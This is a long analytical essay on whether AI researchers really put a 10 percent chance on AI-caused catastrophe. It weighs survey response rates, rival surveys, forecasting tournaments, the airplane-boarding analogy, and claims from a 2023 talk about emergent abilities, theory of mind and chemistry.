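This argument is weaker for the survey Harris cited, because 27 percent of the 2022 respondents did not finish. In the worst case, all of them would have answered below 10 percent, and the share among everyone who started would fall from 50 to 36 percent. That is unlikely, because the extinction questions came so late that most of those who quit probably never saw them. Also, if the 2022 dropouts had been mostly unworried, the share should have fallen in 2023, when nearly everyone finished, but it stayed at about half.

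AI Impacts also looked up the demographic details of many people who had not responded in 2023. Women took part at about two-thirds of the average rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. But only about one in ten of the people invited were women, so their lower participation can't have changed the results much. People who had been undergraduates in Asia took part at 84 percent of the average rate and gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment, so having more of them would have made the results more alarming. These comparisons can reveal a bias only if it follows gender, education or some other detail that AI Impacts could look up. They would not show, for example, whether worried men responded more often than unworried men of the same age in the same department.

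Grace's best evidence concerns the people most likely to have sought out the survey. AI Impacts asked respondents how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and only 10.3 percent said it had been a particular interest. Nearly all professional AI safety researchers would be in that group. If everyone in that group had answered 10 percent or more and none of them belonged in the sample, removing them would lower the half that Harris cited to about 44 percent.

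Grace then looked only at respondents who had thought about the subject "a little" or "very little", meaning that it had come up in conversation a few times at most. Their median was 5 percent, the same as for the whole group. People who have thought so little about a danger are unlikely to have spent 15 minutes on a survey because they feared it, so a greater willingness to respond among worried researchers can't explain the 5 percent median.

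But this test combines the different versions of the extinction question, so it supports Grace's 5 percent rather than the 10 percent that Harris quoted. It also doesn't cover people who never replied. Researchers who ignored the invitation because they find the subject silly might have given different answers from respondents who had thought about it just as little. And if people who have barely thought about a question give the same median as everyone else, the median may reflect a first impression that many researchers share rather than a considered judgement.

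Grace cites an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26 percent, with about 10 percent expected for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. This makes the 15 percent response rate of her 2023 survey look ordinary. The 2022 survey's 17 percent compares less well, because that survey went to only 4,271 people. An ordinary response rate does not rule out bias, since other surveys may be biased too.

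The sceptic in the comments suggested inviting fewer people and paying each $100. The survey's team replied that it had already tried $100 and that, if anything, fewer people had responded. Grace still lists non-response as one of the survey's main limitations, and says the team could pay some people much more than $50 and measure how the results change. That would be a better test than the indirect ones because it would include some people who otherwise wouldn't respond.

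### Researchers who objected to the questions

The critics who spoke to Scientific American were discussing the 2023 survey, but most of their objections also apply to the earlier one. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), read the questions and declined to answer, saying that many of them took the perspective of an "AI-doomer". His refusal is a clear example of the bias that Grace considers small, since he stayed out because of his views, and someone with those views might well have given a low number.

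It is hard to know how many others did the same. In 2024, AI Impacts sent non-respondents a link where they could explain why they had not taken part. Of tens of thousands of people, only 12 did, and two of them said they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research. One objected that long-term risks were getting attention at the expense of "systemic problems", and the other objected to advocacy for slowing AI down. Grace suggests that such refusals might account for about 10 percent of non-respondents, though she doubts the share is that high. If 10 percent did refuse for this reason, and none of them would have answered 10 percent or more, Harris's half would become 46 percent, provided the other non-respondents were like the respondents. Twelve replies are too few to establish the share, but by this calculation it would take many people like Dietterich to change the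 result much.

Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and later regretted it. He objected that the survey invited "baseless speculation" about extinction without specifying how it would happen. His participation shows that the sample included people hostile to the subject. But his complaint is about what the answers mean, which would be a problem even if everyone had responded.

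Dietterich also objected that some questions told people to assume that machines would outperform humans at every task. Many researchers don't accept this assumption. In a survey of 475 AAAI members that O'Donovan and colleagues summarise, 76 percent thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence. Dietterich's objection is a good one for the outcomes question, which contains the assumption, but it doesn't apply to the control question, because respondents who doubted that such machines would ever exist could give lower answers.

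Dietterich argued more broadly that most respondents were probably not doing a careful risk analysis, and he wanted funding for people to do one. Grace replied that it was important to know whether researchers took the risk seriously, and that there should be "at least one survey" about it. These are different issues, because a survey can show what researchers think without showing that they have good grounds for it. Harris's sentence was about what they think.

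### The University College London survey

The University College London survey seems at first to contradict Harris. In June and July 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Of the 3,718 answers, only 3.4 percent were about existential risk, which covered fears that advanced AI could cause catastrophic or irreversible harm. Malicious use was the most common worry, at 10.6 percent, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs.

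The two surveys can both be right because their questions differed. Suppose a researcher is certain that AI-generated misinformation is already damaging elections, and also sees a 10 percent chance that humans will eventually lose control of AI with disastrous results. This researcher could truthfully write "misinformation" on the London team's form and "10" on AI Impacts' form. If every researcher agreed, the London team would report that nobody named existential risk, while AI Impacts would report that everybody gave it at least a 10 percent chance.

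When the 2023 respondents to the AI Impacts survey rated possible scenarios, they were also much more concerned about misinformation than about loss of control. The same sample gave the alarming probabilities, so the two surveys' results could differ even if both sampled the same kinds of researchers.

The form of the question also affects the answers. People answer an open question with what comes to mind first, and they may leave out a serious danger because it seems distant. The control question names the danger and asks for a number, which people may make up on the spot. O'Donovan and colleagues object that such questions treat researchers as though they had special access to the future, and hide how diverse and uncertain their opinions are. That is a reasonable objection to relying on forecasts alone. But a question that allows only one worry also hides much of what researchers think,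 because they can't report their other worries.

The 3.4 percent also depends on how the team sorted the answers. Ananya Karanam, who did most of the sorting by hand, writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that subjective judgement shaped the categories, and that the figure "doesn't tell the full story" because a larger group was worried about controlling advanced AI. That group has its own category, "alignment and control", at 4.0 percent. An answer could belong to more than one category, so the two together cover at most 7.4 percent of the answers, close to the 7.1 percent for jobs. The team used about fifty categories, which made it hard for any single worry to look common.

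Even so, the survey is a problem for Harris's use of his figure as a sign of how alarmed researchers were. Few of the London respondents seemed preoccupied with losing control of AI. Only 9 percent said that AI's risks outweighed its benefits, while 87 percent thought the benefits were at least as great. It is hard to see how half of a profession could take a 10 percent chance of extinction seriously and still give those answers. Perhaps they expect enormous benefits, or perhaps many of them answer "10" without feeling in much danger.

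The AI Impacts respondents also combined hope and fear. In 2023, 68 percent thought that high-level machine intelligence was more likely to turn out well than badly, but nearly half of those optimists gave at least a 5 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome. O'Donovan and colleagues also cite Bao and colleagues' survey of 2,352 AI scientists, in which about 41 percent saw both high risks and high benefits. In the London survey, researchers who thought artificial general intelligence was inevitable were more likely than those who didn't to worry about existential risk, but Tech Brew (2025) reports that they were also more likely to favour fast development.

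Non-response is at least as serious a problem for the London survey. The team invited 99,516 people and offered no payment. Of these, 7,595 started the survey, 5,318 completed it and 4,260 were included in the analysis. Grace calculates a 4 percent response rate from the number analysed, but the 15 percent she gives for her own AI Impacts survey counts everyone who answered any question. The London team's 7.6 percent, which counts everyone who started, is the fairer comparison, and it makes the AI Impacts rate about twice as high rather than four times. O'Donovan and colleagues acknowledge that people interested in such questions were probably more likely to answer them. A critic who rejects Harris's figure because of its response rate can't consistently use the 3 percent to refute it.

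### Samples that chose themselves

Some other figures come from people who were easier to reach. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people, about 10 percent of the 1,090 contacted by email. Most of those contacted were NeurIPS authors, but they also included about 100 doctoral students, around 20 of Field's LinkedIn connections and AI safety researchers from a fellowship in Cambridge. Because Field chose some of the people invited, the survey's percentages are weak evidence of what AI researchers in general think.

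The survey is more useful for showing that one person can hold two opinions that seem opposed. Seventy-seven percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent agreed that people generally overstate those risks. These add up to 120 percent, so if the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth agreed with both. A journalist could use the survey to report either that most experts are worried about catastrophe or that nearly half think the worry is exaggerated.

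An event at Harvard in March 2026 is an extreme case of self-selection. Nate Soares gave a talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he co-wrote, and the audience answered a version of the general extinction question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that among the 89 people who completed the survey both before and after the event, the median rose from about 50 percent to about 70 percent. The median in the 2023 survey of researchers was 5 percent.

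Kestin and Soares name self-selection as a likely reason for the difference, since these people chose to spend an evening on a book with that title. They also changed the question by asking people to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded". About 129 of the roughly 180 people in the room filled in the first survey, a 72 percent response rate that would meet the medical journals' standard. That didn't make the respondents representative of anyone else, because the selection happened before the survey began. The audience shows how far an announced topic can shift a sample, and why the vague wording of AI Impacts' invitation matters.

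In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. The signatures show that many people inside the companies are concerned and willing to put their names to it. But a petition has no response rate, and people who didn't sign may have disagreed, feared for their jobs or never seen the statement, so the signatures don't show what share of employees agree. The Attack Surface, a newsletter, reports that 20 of 25 interviewees ranked the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. That is a striking level of agreement, but 25 interviews can't establish how common the view is in the field.

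### Newer surveys

A more recent survey may show that opinion has moved. Sandle (2026) reported on 7 November, in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, that more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. This is closer to what Harris and Raskin wanted to know, since it concerns what researchers think the companies should do. But it can't confirm the figure in the talk, because researchers may want a slowdown over jobs or cyberattacks, or may see a 10 percent chance of catastrophe and still want to continue because of the benefits. Whether the result holds for most AI researchers also depends on whom the survey invited and how many of them answered.

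The best comparison with Harris's figure would be the 2024 ESPAI, which used nearly the same questions as the earlier rounds. In June 2026 the AI Impacts FAQ still listed its results as "coming soon". When they appear, they will show what researchers thought in 2024, before much of the progress that has since led some prominent forecasters to change their minds.

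## Whether the airplane comparison holds

Harris put the airplane comparison as a question, but it implies an argument that goes roughly like this:

1. If half of a plane's engineers see at least a 10 percent chance that it will crash, you should not board it.
2. Half of AI researchers see at least a 10 percent chance that AI will end in disaster for humanity.
3. The researchers' numbers deserve as much trust as the engineers' would, and refusing AI is much like refusing a flight.
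4. So we should not board, and companies should stop hurrying us aboard.

Harris offered a statistic for the claim about researchers, but he left his audience to assume that the airplane and AI cases are alike. Most of the comparison's problems come from that assumption.

### How safe a plane has to be

No sensible person would board the plane Harris describes, even if the engineers put the risk far below 10 percent. In the early 2010s Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT, put the risk of death for airline passengers in the United States at one in 45 million flights, according to a New York Times article quoted on the blog Afflictor. A 10 percent risk is 4.5 million times as high.

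Odds that sound safe can still be unacceptable. *Airliner Crashes that Shouldn't Have Happened*, an article on Columbia University's computer science website, gives the example of an airliner model that has one fatal crash in 300,000 takeoffs. A Boeing 737 Max 8 takes off about 1,000 times a year, so at that rate a fleet of 300 of them would have an average of about one fatal crash a year.

This part of the argument therefore doesn't depend much on whether exactly half of the engineers are worried. If half of them said 10 percent and the other half said zero, their average estimate would be 5 percent, which is still too high a risk for any airline to sell tickets.

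A fairer comparison would allow for time, though. A flight lasts a few hours, while the survey's respondents were thinking of decades or longer. Someone who took one flight every day from 2022 to 2100 would take about 28,500 flights and, at Barnett's rate, would have roughly a 1 in 1,600 chance of dying in a crash. Ten percent is still about 160 times as high, so Harris's point holds, but the difference is much smaller.

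### What the engineers know

An aircraft engineer who sees a 10 percent chance of a crash has probably found a problem, such as a crack in a wing or a bad test result, and can compare it with the records of many similar planes. The people who answered the 2022 survey had no such evidence or records. They were guessing about machines that did not exist, and most of them did not work on AI's risks.

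Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, describe the subject as having "slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies for long-run outcomes". Forecasters must wait a very long time to learn whether they were right, and nobody would be left to score a correct forecast of extinction. It is also hard to find nearer events that would test their judgement well.

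Aircraft engineers, too, sometimes make mistakes despite having good data. The Columbia article describes software on the 737 Max that automatically pitched the nose down when a stall seemed likely. Pilots could not stop the dive with the elevator, the control that normally raises and lowers the nose, and Boeing chose not to describe the software in the flight manual. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, before regulators grounded the rest. With AI, the worry is that no one would survive the first failure to prevent another.

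A defender of Harris could also argue that the lack of data helps his case. You would hardly feel better about boarding if the engineers told you that they had no failure records or tested models and that 10 percent was only a guess.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, make a more formal argument for caution of this kind. They point out that when an expert calculates the probability of a disaster, the result holds only if the expert's argument is sound. The full probability has two parts:

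chance of disaster = (chance if the argument is sound × chance that it is sound) + (chance if it is flawed × chance that it is flawed)

Suppose an expert calculates that the risk of a disaster is one in a billion. There is a one in a thousand chance that the calculation is flawed, and if it is, the chance of disaster is one in a thousand. The overall risk is then about one in a million, a thousand times what the expert calculated, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. The paper's main example is the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, for which scientists had calculated very small risks of catastrophe.

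This is a good reason to distrust anyone who calculates that the risk from AI is one in a billion, but it gives much less support to an estimate of 10 percent. If the reasoning behind a tiny estimate is wrong, the true risk can hardly be much lower. A mistake in the reasoning behind 10 percent could mean that the true risk is higher or that it is close to zero.

A lack of data can't be enough to rule out flying, or nobody would ever have flown a new plane. Aircraft makers deal with this by first sending up test pilots without passengers. Harris and Raskin similarly asked regulators to treat AI models as unsafe until their makers show otherwise, and that request doesn't depend on the 10 percent figure being right. But it would help only with dangers that testing can reveal, and a model that could cause extinction might be dangerous even to test.

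### Which plane, and who can refuse

Harris's question is about a plane that is ready to board, and the people he described as boarding were using ChatGPT and Snapchat's chatbot. The respondents, however, were answering a question about "future advanced AI systems", with no date.

Even researchers who are very worried about AI distinguish existing systems from future ones. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, calls the risk from existing models "low", according to Outlook India's *AI Could 'Kill All Humans'*. He worries about future systems that could improve themselves and gain abilities beyond human control. The 2026 International AI Safety Report also found that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026).

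Axios published a better version of the comparison in September 2026, in which Boeing's head of safety tells you before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one in ten chance of ending in catastrophe and that Boeing still doesn't know how to make it safe. You could reasonably take today's flight and still demand that Boeing stop work on the next model.

In 2023, Harris and Raskin wanted to slow the public release of AI models while research and development continued. If the danger lies in future systems, their request would have delayed boarding on today's plane while work on the next one went ahead. They could answer that the rush to release products drives companies to build more powerful systems so quickly. That may well be true, but it is an argument about competition, which the airplane comparison doesn't strengthen.

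A traveller who refuses a flight also loses only the fare and perhaps a holiday, whereas a world without advanced AI would lose whatever medicines, discoveries and wealth AI would have brought. A patient with a fatal illness may sensibly agree to an operation that carries a 10 percent risk of death, because refusing it is dangerous too. Someone who expects AI to cure most diseases will think humanity is more like the patient than the traveller.

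But few people propose giving up AI forever, so the relevant loss is usually the one caused by delay. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, a ten-year delay would lead to 60 million deaths that AI could have prevented. If the same delay lowered the chance of extinction by one percentage point, it would save an average of 80 million of the 8 billion people now alive, without counting anyone not yet born. If AI could prevent half of all deaths, the delay would have to lower the risk by almost 4 points to make up for the lives lost. Nobody knows how much safer ten more years would make AI, and the answer matters more to the decision than whether researchers put the risk at 5 percent or 10.

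The patient also consents to the operation, and the traveller chooses to fly. Most people had no say in whether companies would build advanced AI, and an extinction would kill even those who had never used a chatbot. This strengthens the presenters' complaint that a few companies are imposing a risk on the public. It also means that no individual can act on the question "Would you get on that plane?", because everyone is already exposed to the risk.

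Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, makes a similar complaint about a more recent warning, which she says leaves people anxious without telling them what to do. For AI, the equivalent of refusing to board would have to be a law or an agreement between countries, and people who would all refuse Harris's flight could easily disagree about its terms.

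### What people mean by 10 percent

The best reason not to take the researchers' numbers at face value is the "1 in X" experiment by Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, and his colleagues. They first asked several hundred college-educated members of the public to give the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage. The median answer was 5 percent for extinction from any cause and 2 percent for extinction caused by AI.

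The team then asked the same people again, showing them about ten examples of known probabilities, down to the 1-in-10-million chance that a random newborn will become president of the United States. In the new format, the median estimate for extinction fell to 1 in 15 million. The median for extinction caused by AI fell to 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower than 2 percent.

The difference is decisive for Harris's comparison. A 2 percent chance of a crash would ground any plane, while a chance of 1 in 30 million is close to the risk Barnett gave for an ordinary flight. The same people, judging the same danger, would have advised either for or against boarding, depending on how they were asked.

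The lower number may not be what they believed. Karger says in an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), that his team later removed the lowest examples from the list, and several participants chose the lowest one left. They may have had no number in mind and meant only "very unlikely". Taken literally, the median answer of 1 in 30 million means that a random newborn is three times as likely to become president as AI is to wipe out humanity this century. It seems doubtful that many people had considered that comparison.

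Karger also describes a New York Times journalist asking Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, for the probability that AI would cause extinction. Khan said that she had to be an optimist and then, as Karger remembers it, gave a figure of about 15 percent. People would not call themselves optimistic about a plane with a 15 percent chance of crashing. Khan may have meant something like "possible, but I don't expect it", and some of the survey's respondents may have used their numbers the same way.

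It is unknown whether AI researchers would react as the public did. When Rodriguez and Harris published the interview in September 2024, Karger's team had not yet tried the new format on experts or superforecasters. In the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, an institute employee expected a smaller effect on both groups, because most of the experts had already formed careful views and superforecasters are more fluent in probability. Another commenter replied that a much smaller effect would still matter. If the new format lowered researchers' answers by a factor of only a thousand, 10 percent would become 1 in 10,000.

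The AI Impacts respondents probably fall between the public and Karger's experts. They work with probabilities, but few had thought much about extinction, so their views were less settled and more easily swayed by the question's wording.

Grace argues in the AI Impacts FAQ that someone who believed the risk was minuscule would have typed 0 or 1, and that the effect would have to distort the whole range of answers. If 5 percent means less than 1 percent, it is hard to know what the many answers of 10 or 50 percent mean. Even if other researchers replicated Karger's result, they would still have to show that the "1 in X" answers were more accurate than percentages. These are good reasons not to replace 10 percent with one in a million, but they don't show that 10 percent is about right.

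Grace calls the forecasts "rough estimates" and thinks urgent, more dedicated analysis would often be a better response to them than acting on the exact numbers. She adds that policymakers can't avoid guessing, because a decision to hurry or regulate a technology depends on a guess about its harms.

The amount of error that would make Harris's comparison fail depends on the standard used to judge it. If the true risk were a tenth of what the respondents said, it would still be 16 times the risk to someone who flies every day until 2100. If it were a hundredth, the two risks would be fairly close.

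### The experts and the trained forecasters

Karger's project compared AI experts' estimates with those of superforecasters, people who are good at estimating risks in general. In a tournament from June to October 2022, the two groups estimated the same dangers and tried to persuade each other. According to Karger, the experts' median estimate for extinction caused by AI by 2100 fell from 6 to 3 percent, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5 to 0.38 percent. He doesn't put much weight on the narrowing, which may have been due to events in the news. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, conclude that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months, although participants could earn money for their best arguments.

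There is some reason to side with the superforecasters. The participants also had to predict one another's answers, and those who did this best tended to see less danger. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that the fifth of experts who best predicted others' views put the chance of extinction from any cause at 1.1 percent, while the worst fifth put it at 32 percent. Perhaps people who understand the arguments on both sides end up less worried, though it is also possible that people with conventional opinions find it easier to guess what others think.

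The experts were not a neutral group either. About 42 percent of them had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI is common, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters.

On AI, however, the experts have the better record so far. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 of the tournament's short-term questions, which had been settled by mid-2025. Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters were further off. They gave a 9.3 percent chance to the score that language models reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics, while the experts gave it 21.4 percent. For MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects, the figures were 7.2 and 25 percent. Across all the questions, including those unrelated to AI, the two groups did about equally well. The superforecasters' larger errors on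 AI weaken the case for trusting them over experts on a technology that is changing this fast, although errors about test scores don't show that their extinction forecasts are wrong.

The table compares these estimates with the daily flyer's 1 in 1,600 chance of dying in a crash by 2100.

| Who gave the estimate | Median chance | Compared with a daily flight until 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts respondents, control question (no deadline) | 10% | About 160 times as high |
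| AI experts in the tournament | 3% | About 47 times as high |
| The public, answering in percentages | 2% | About 32 times as high |
| Superforecasters in the tournament | 0.38% | 6 times as high |
| Sceptics in a follow-up study | 0.12% | Almost twice as high |
| The public, answering "1 in X" | 1 in 30 million | About 19,000 times lower |

The sceptics in the table took part in a smaller project in 2023. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were not for *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, and had them work through their differences for eight weeks. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on it. By the end, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 (extinction or a collapse from which civilisation would not recover) had fallen from 25 to 20 percent, while the sceptics' had risen from 0.10 to 0.12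 percent.

Yet many of the sceptics found their own forecasts worryingly high. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another thought governments should respond to a 1 percent chance of 60 percent of humanity dying as they would to a 25 percent chance of it. Much of the disagreement was about timing, since the sceptics put the chance of extinction or other severe harm from AI over the next thousand years at 30 percent, and the worried group put it at 40 percent.

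This is probably the best support for Harris's comparison. After weeks of argument, people who thought the danger more than a hundred times smaller than their opponents did still didn't consider it small enough to ignore. But these were a few volunteers, most of them experienced forecasters, and nobody tested whether their estimates would also have dropped sharply in the "1 in X" format.

### When the engineer has a name

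In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused the leading AI companies of gambling with people's lives, in a post that had over 110 million views within days. Hubinger gave his estimate of over 10 percent in a public reply, agreeing with Coxon that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He added that Anthropic lacked a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to solve the problem, according to Fortune (2026).

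Hubinger's 10 percent is a different kind of evidence from the survey's. He specified extinction and a deadline. He also gave the estimate under his own name, so people can ask him for his reasons, and ask why if he changes his mind, which they can't do with the survey's anonymous respondents.

However, Hubinger speaks only for himself. People who fear extinction are more likely to choose a career in AI safety, and the public mostly hears from those who decide to speak. A named researcher's explanation is therefore less useful than a survey for estimating how common a worry is, but more useful for judging whether it is justified.

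Hubinger's number still has the weaknesses of the respondents' numbers, including the lack of failure data on superintelligence. His remark that Anthropic lacks a plan is more useful to a passenger than his percentage, because it concerns the present and he is in a good position to know.

The two researchers' actions are harder to interpret. An aircraft engineer who saw a 10 percent chance of a crash would surely refuse to let the plane take off. Coxon left, but Hubinger was still at Anthropic when he gave his estimate. His staying might suggest that he doesn't mean 10 percent in the way an engineer would, but it is just as consistent with the race that Harris described, in which one person's resignation would not stop AI development and someone who stays might make it safer.

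Other well-known people in AI have given estimates too far apart to combine usefully. Axios lists the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy at 99.99 percent, Elon Musk at around 20, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at 10 to 25. Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, says only that doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Some mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control. Geoffrey Hinton, who has given a range himself, told CNN that anyone who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess".

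Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI and joined its board that same week, warned of a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. He put no number on it there. But Axios reports that he also wrote that he expects humanity to permanently lose control of superintelligence if companies build it without more robust alignment, and that most people could then die. This is closer to what a good aircraft engineer would tell a passenger, because it identifies what is missing and what he expects to happen without it. Other researchers can check whether he is right about what is missing, which they can't do with a percentage.

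## The talk's other factual claims

Weiss-Blatt considers the extinction figure part of a misleading talk, while defenders respond that the talk was right about where AI was heading. Eight of Harris and Raskin's other claims are specific enough to compare with what people knew in March 2023 and, in most cases, with what has happened since.

### Abilities that appear suddenly

Besides arithmetic, Raskin's examples of sudden abilities included a model that had learned to answer questions only in English and then, at a larger size, began answering them in Persian. He said nobody could explain such jumps.

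He was describing a well-known idea in the field. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody can predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. Their examples included arithmetic and Persian question answering, according to *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* (2026). Harris supported the claim with a remark by Google's Jeff Dean, one of the sixteen authors, that there were "few compelling explanations" for these abilities. This was an accurate account of the published research in March 2023.

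Two months later, Stanford publicised a different explanation in Stanford HAI's *AI’s Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023). Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that the jumps come mostly from the way researchers score the answers. A model writes the answer to a sum in small pieces called tokens, which here can be thought of as digits. If a grader gives credit only when every token is right, then roughly:

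chance of a correct answer = (chance that each token is correct)^(number of tokens)

If an answer has five tokens and the chance of getting each one right rises from 50 to 80 to 95 percent, the chance of a fully correct answer rises from 3 to 33 to 77 percent. The score seems to jump suddenly even though the model is improving steadily.

Schaeffer and his colleagues tested this on GPT-3 models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted how many tokens were wrong instead of marking whole answers right or wrong, the jump disappeared. When they added more test questions, they found that even the smallest model did better than chance. They also found that over 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules.

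Arithmetic was therefore a poor example, though Raskin couldn't have known that yet. But a sum with one wrong digit is still wrong, so the improvement is still sudden for anyone who needs the right answer. The same would be true of a dangerous task that fails unless every step is right.

Scoring does not explain every case either. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports sharp rises even in the probability of the correct token, which is a gradual measure. The researchers could also make an ability appear earlier by altering a few attention heads, the parts of a model that determine which earlier words it draws on. A November 2026 review, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, concludes that scoring accounts for some of the reported jumps but not all. It is still unclear which jumps reflect a real change inside the model.

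Google made a similar claim, that a program had learned Bengali without being trained on it, which turned out to be wrong because Bengali was in its training data. In Techdirt, Weiss-Blatt warns against repeating that claim. Raskin was more careful about Persian, telling the audience that the model had already been exposed to many languages but had been trained to answer questions only in English.

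### The mind of a nine-year-old

Raskin said that GPT's theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people think, had reached the "strategy level" of a four-year-old in 2020, a seven-year-old by January 2022 and almost a nine-year-old by that November. The two ages for 2022 match those in a preprint that Michal Kosinski of Stanford posted in February 2023.

Kosinski used false-belief tasks, which psychologists give to children. In one of them, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and can't see inside. To answer correctly, a child has to realise that Sam will expect chocolate. The November 2022 version of GPT-3.5 solved 93 percent of the tasks.

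*Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman 2023), a reply available before the talk, changed the stories so that Sam had no reason to expect chocolate. In one version the bag was transparent, in another Sam couldn't read, and in a third she had filled the bag with popcorn herself. The model still completed the sentence about her belief with "chocolate", with probabilities of 95, 98 and 87 percent. Ullman compared it to a machine that gets a hundred easy multiplications right but fails completely on 213 × 261, and so has an excellent average without having learned to multiply.

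Kosinski then lowered his own estimates. In a version of *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* dated the same month as the talk, Kosinski (2023) reported that the same model solved 90 percent of the tasks, the level of a seven-year-old. After criticism from reviewers and others, he added control stories in which the character's belief is true, and counted a task as solved only if the model answered all 16 of its prompts correctly. In *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, Kosinski (2023) reports that the model then solved only 20 percent, while GPT-4 solved 75 percent, about as many as six-year-olds.

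The drop from 93 to 20 percent makes the first result look worse than it was. A model that answered 90 percent of the individual prompts correctly, with its mistakes scattered at random, would get all 16 right only about 19 percent of the time. Schaeffer and his colleagues found the same effect in arithmetic. But Ullman's results suggest that the mistakes were not random, since the model kept failing when the character had good reason to know the truth.

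The speakers also claimed more than the preprint showed. Kosinski had tested whether models could follow a character's mistaken belief, a much narrower skill than the "strategy level" of a child. Raskin and Harris agreed that the ability had gone unnoticed for two years, although the version that supposedly matched a nine-year-old was less than four months old.

Later models have done much better. *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026) finds that leading models often pass simple false-belief tests but still score below people on harder ones. Scores on some of the harder tests rose substantially when a separate program kept track of who moved what, so those tests may mainly measure whether a model can do that tracking itself.

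Ullman's worry also persists. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) includes results for o1-preview, an OpenAI model from 2024, on reworded stories. The model got every false-belief question right but only 36 percent of the true-belief ones, as if it had learned to answer that characters are wrong. *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen, 2024) offers a more charitable explanation for some failures, suggesting that models often miss the common-sense step from "the bag is transparent" to "Sam knows what is in it".

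The claim about the nine-year-old was overstated, and anyone who looked for criticism of the preprint in early March could have found some.

### Chemistry that nobody taught

Harris said that these models had "silently taught themselves research-grade chemistry", that ChatGPT was better at it than many AIs built for the purpose, and that people had discovered this only the week before. He then said ChatGPT had put the making of a chemical weapon within reach of 100 million people.

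He named no source, but the claim closely resembles the work of Kevin Jablonka and his colleagues, who released a preprint on GPT-3 and chemistry in February 2023. *Leveraging large language models for predictive chemistry* describes how the team fine-tuned GPT-3, training it further on chemical questions and their correct answers. The model then predicted things like the properties of molecules and the yields of reactions. It matched or beat conventional methods, especially when there were few examples to learn from.

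If this was Harris's source, he got most of it wrong. The chemists had taught the model the tasks, and the model was a specially adapted GPT-3, not the ChatGPT the public was using. The finding was also more than a week old, because Jablonka, Schwaller and Smit had presented an earlier version, *Is GPT-3 all you need for machine learning for chemistry?*, at a workshop in 2022. Predicting whether a substance dissolves is also very different from guiding an amateur through making a weapon.

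Harris was right that the adapted model could compete with specialised ones and that OpenAI had not designed GPT-3 for chemistry. But Melanie Mitchell gives an ordinary explanation for GPT-3's knowledge of chemistry in *Thoughts on a Crazy Week in AI News*, which is that its training data included a lot of text on the subject. Senator Murphy repeated the worst part of the claim when he posted that ChatGPT had "decided to teach itself".

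His broader concern has held up better. *A framework for evaluating the chemical knowledge and reasoning abilities* (2025), which compares language models with human chemists, finds "impressive chemical capabilities" and calls for more research to make the models safer. This supports concern about what general-purpose models know, but it doesn't make the 2023 claim true.

### Competition mathematics

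Raskin's claim about the forecasters who underestimated AI's progress in competition mathematics is the most accurate of the eight. These forecasters were professionals competing for a share of $30,000.

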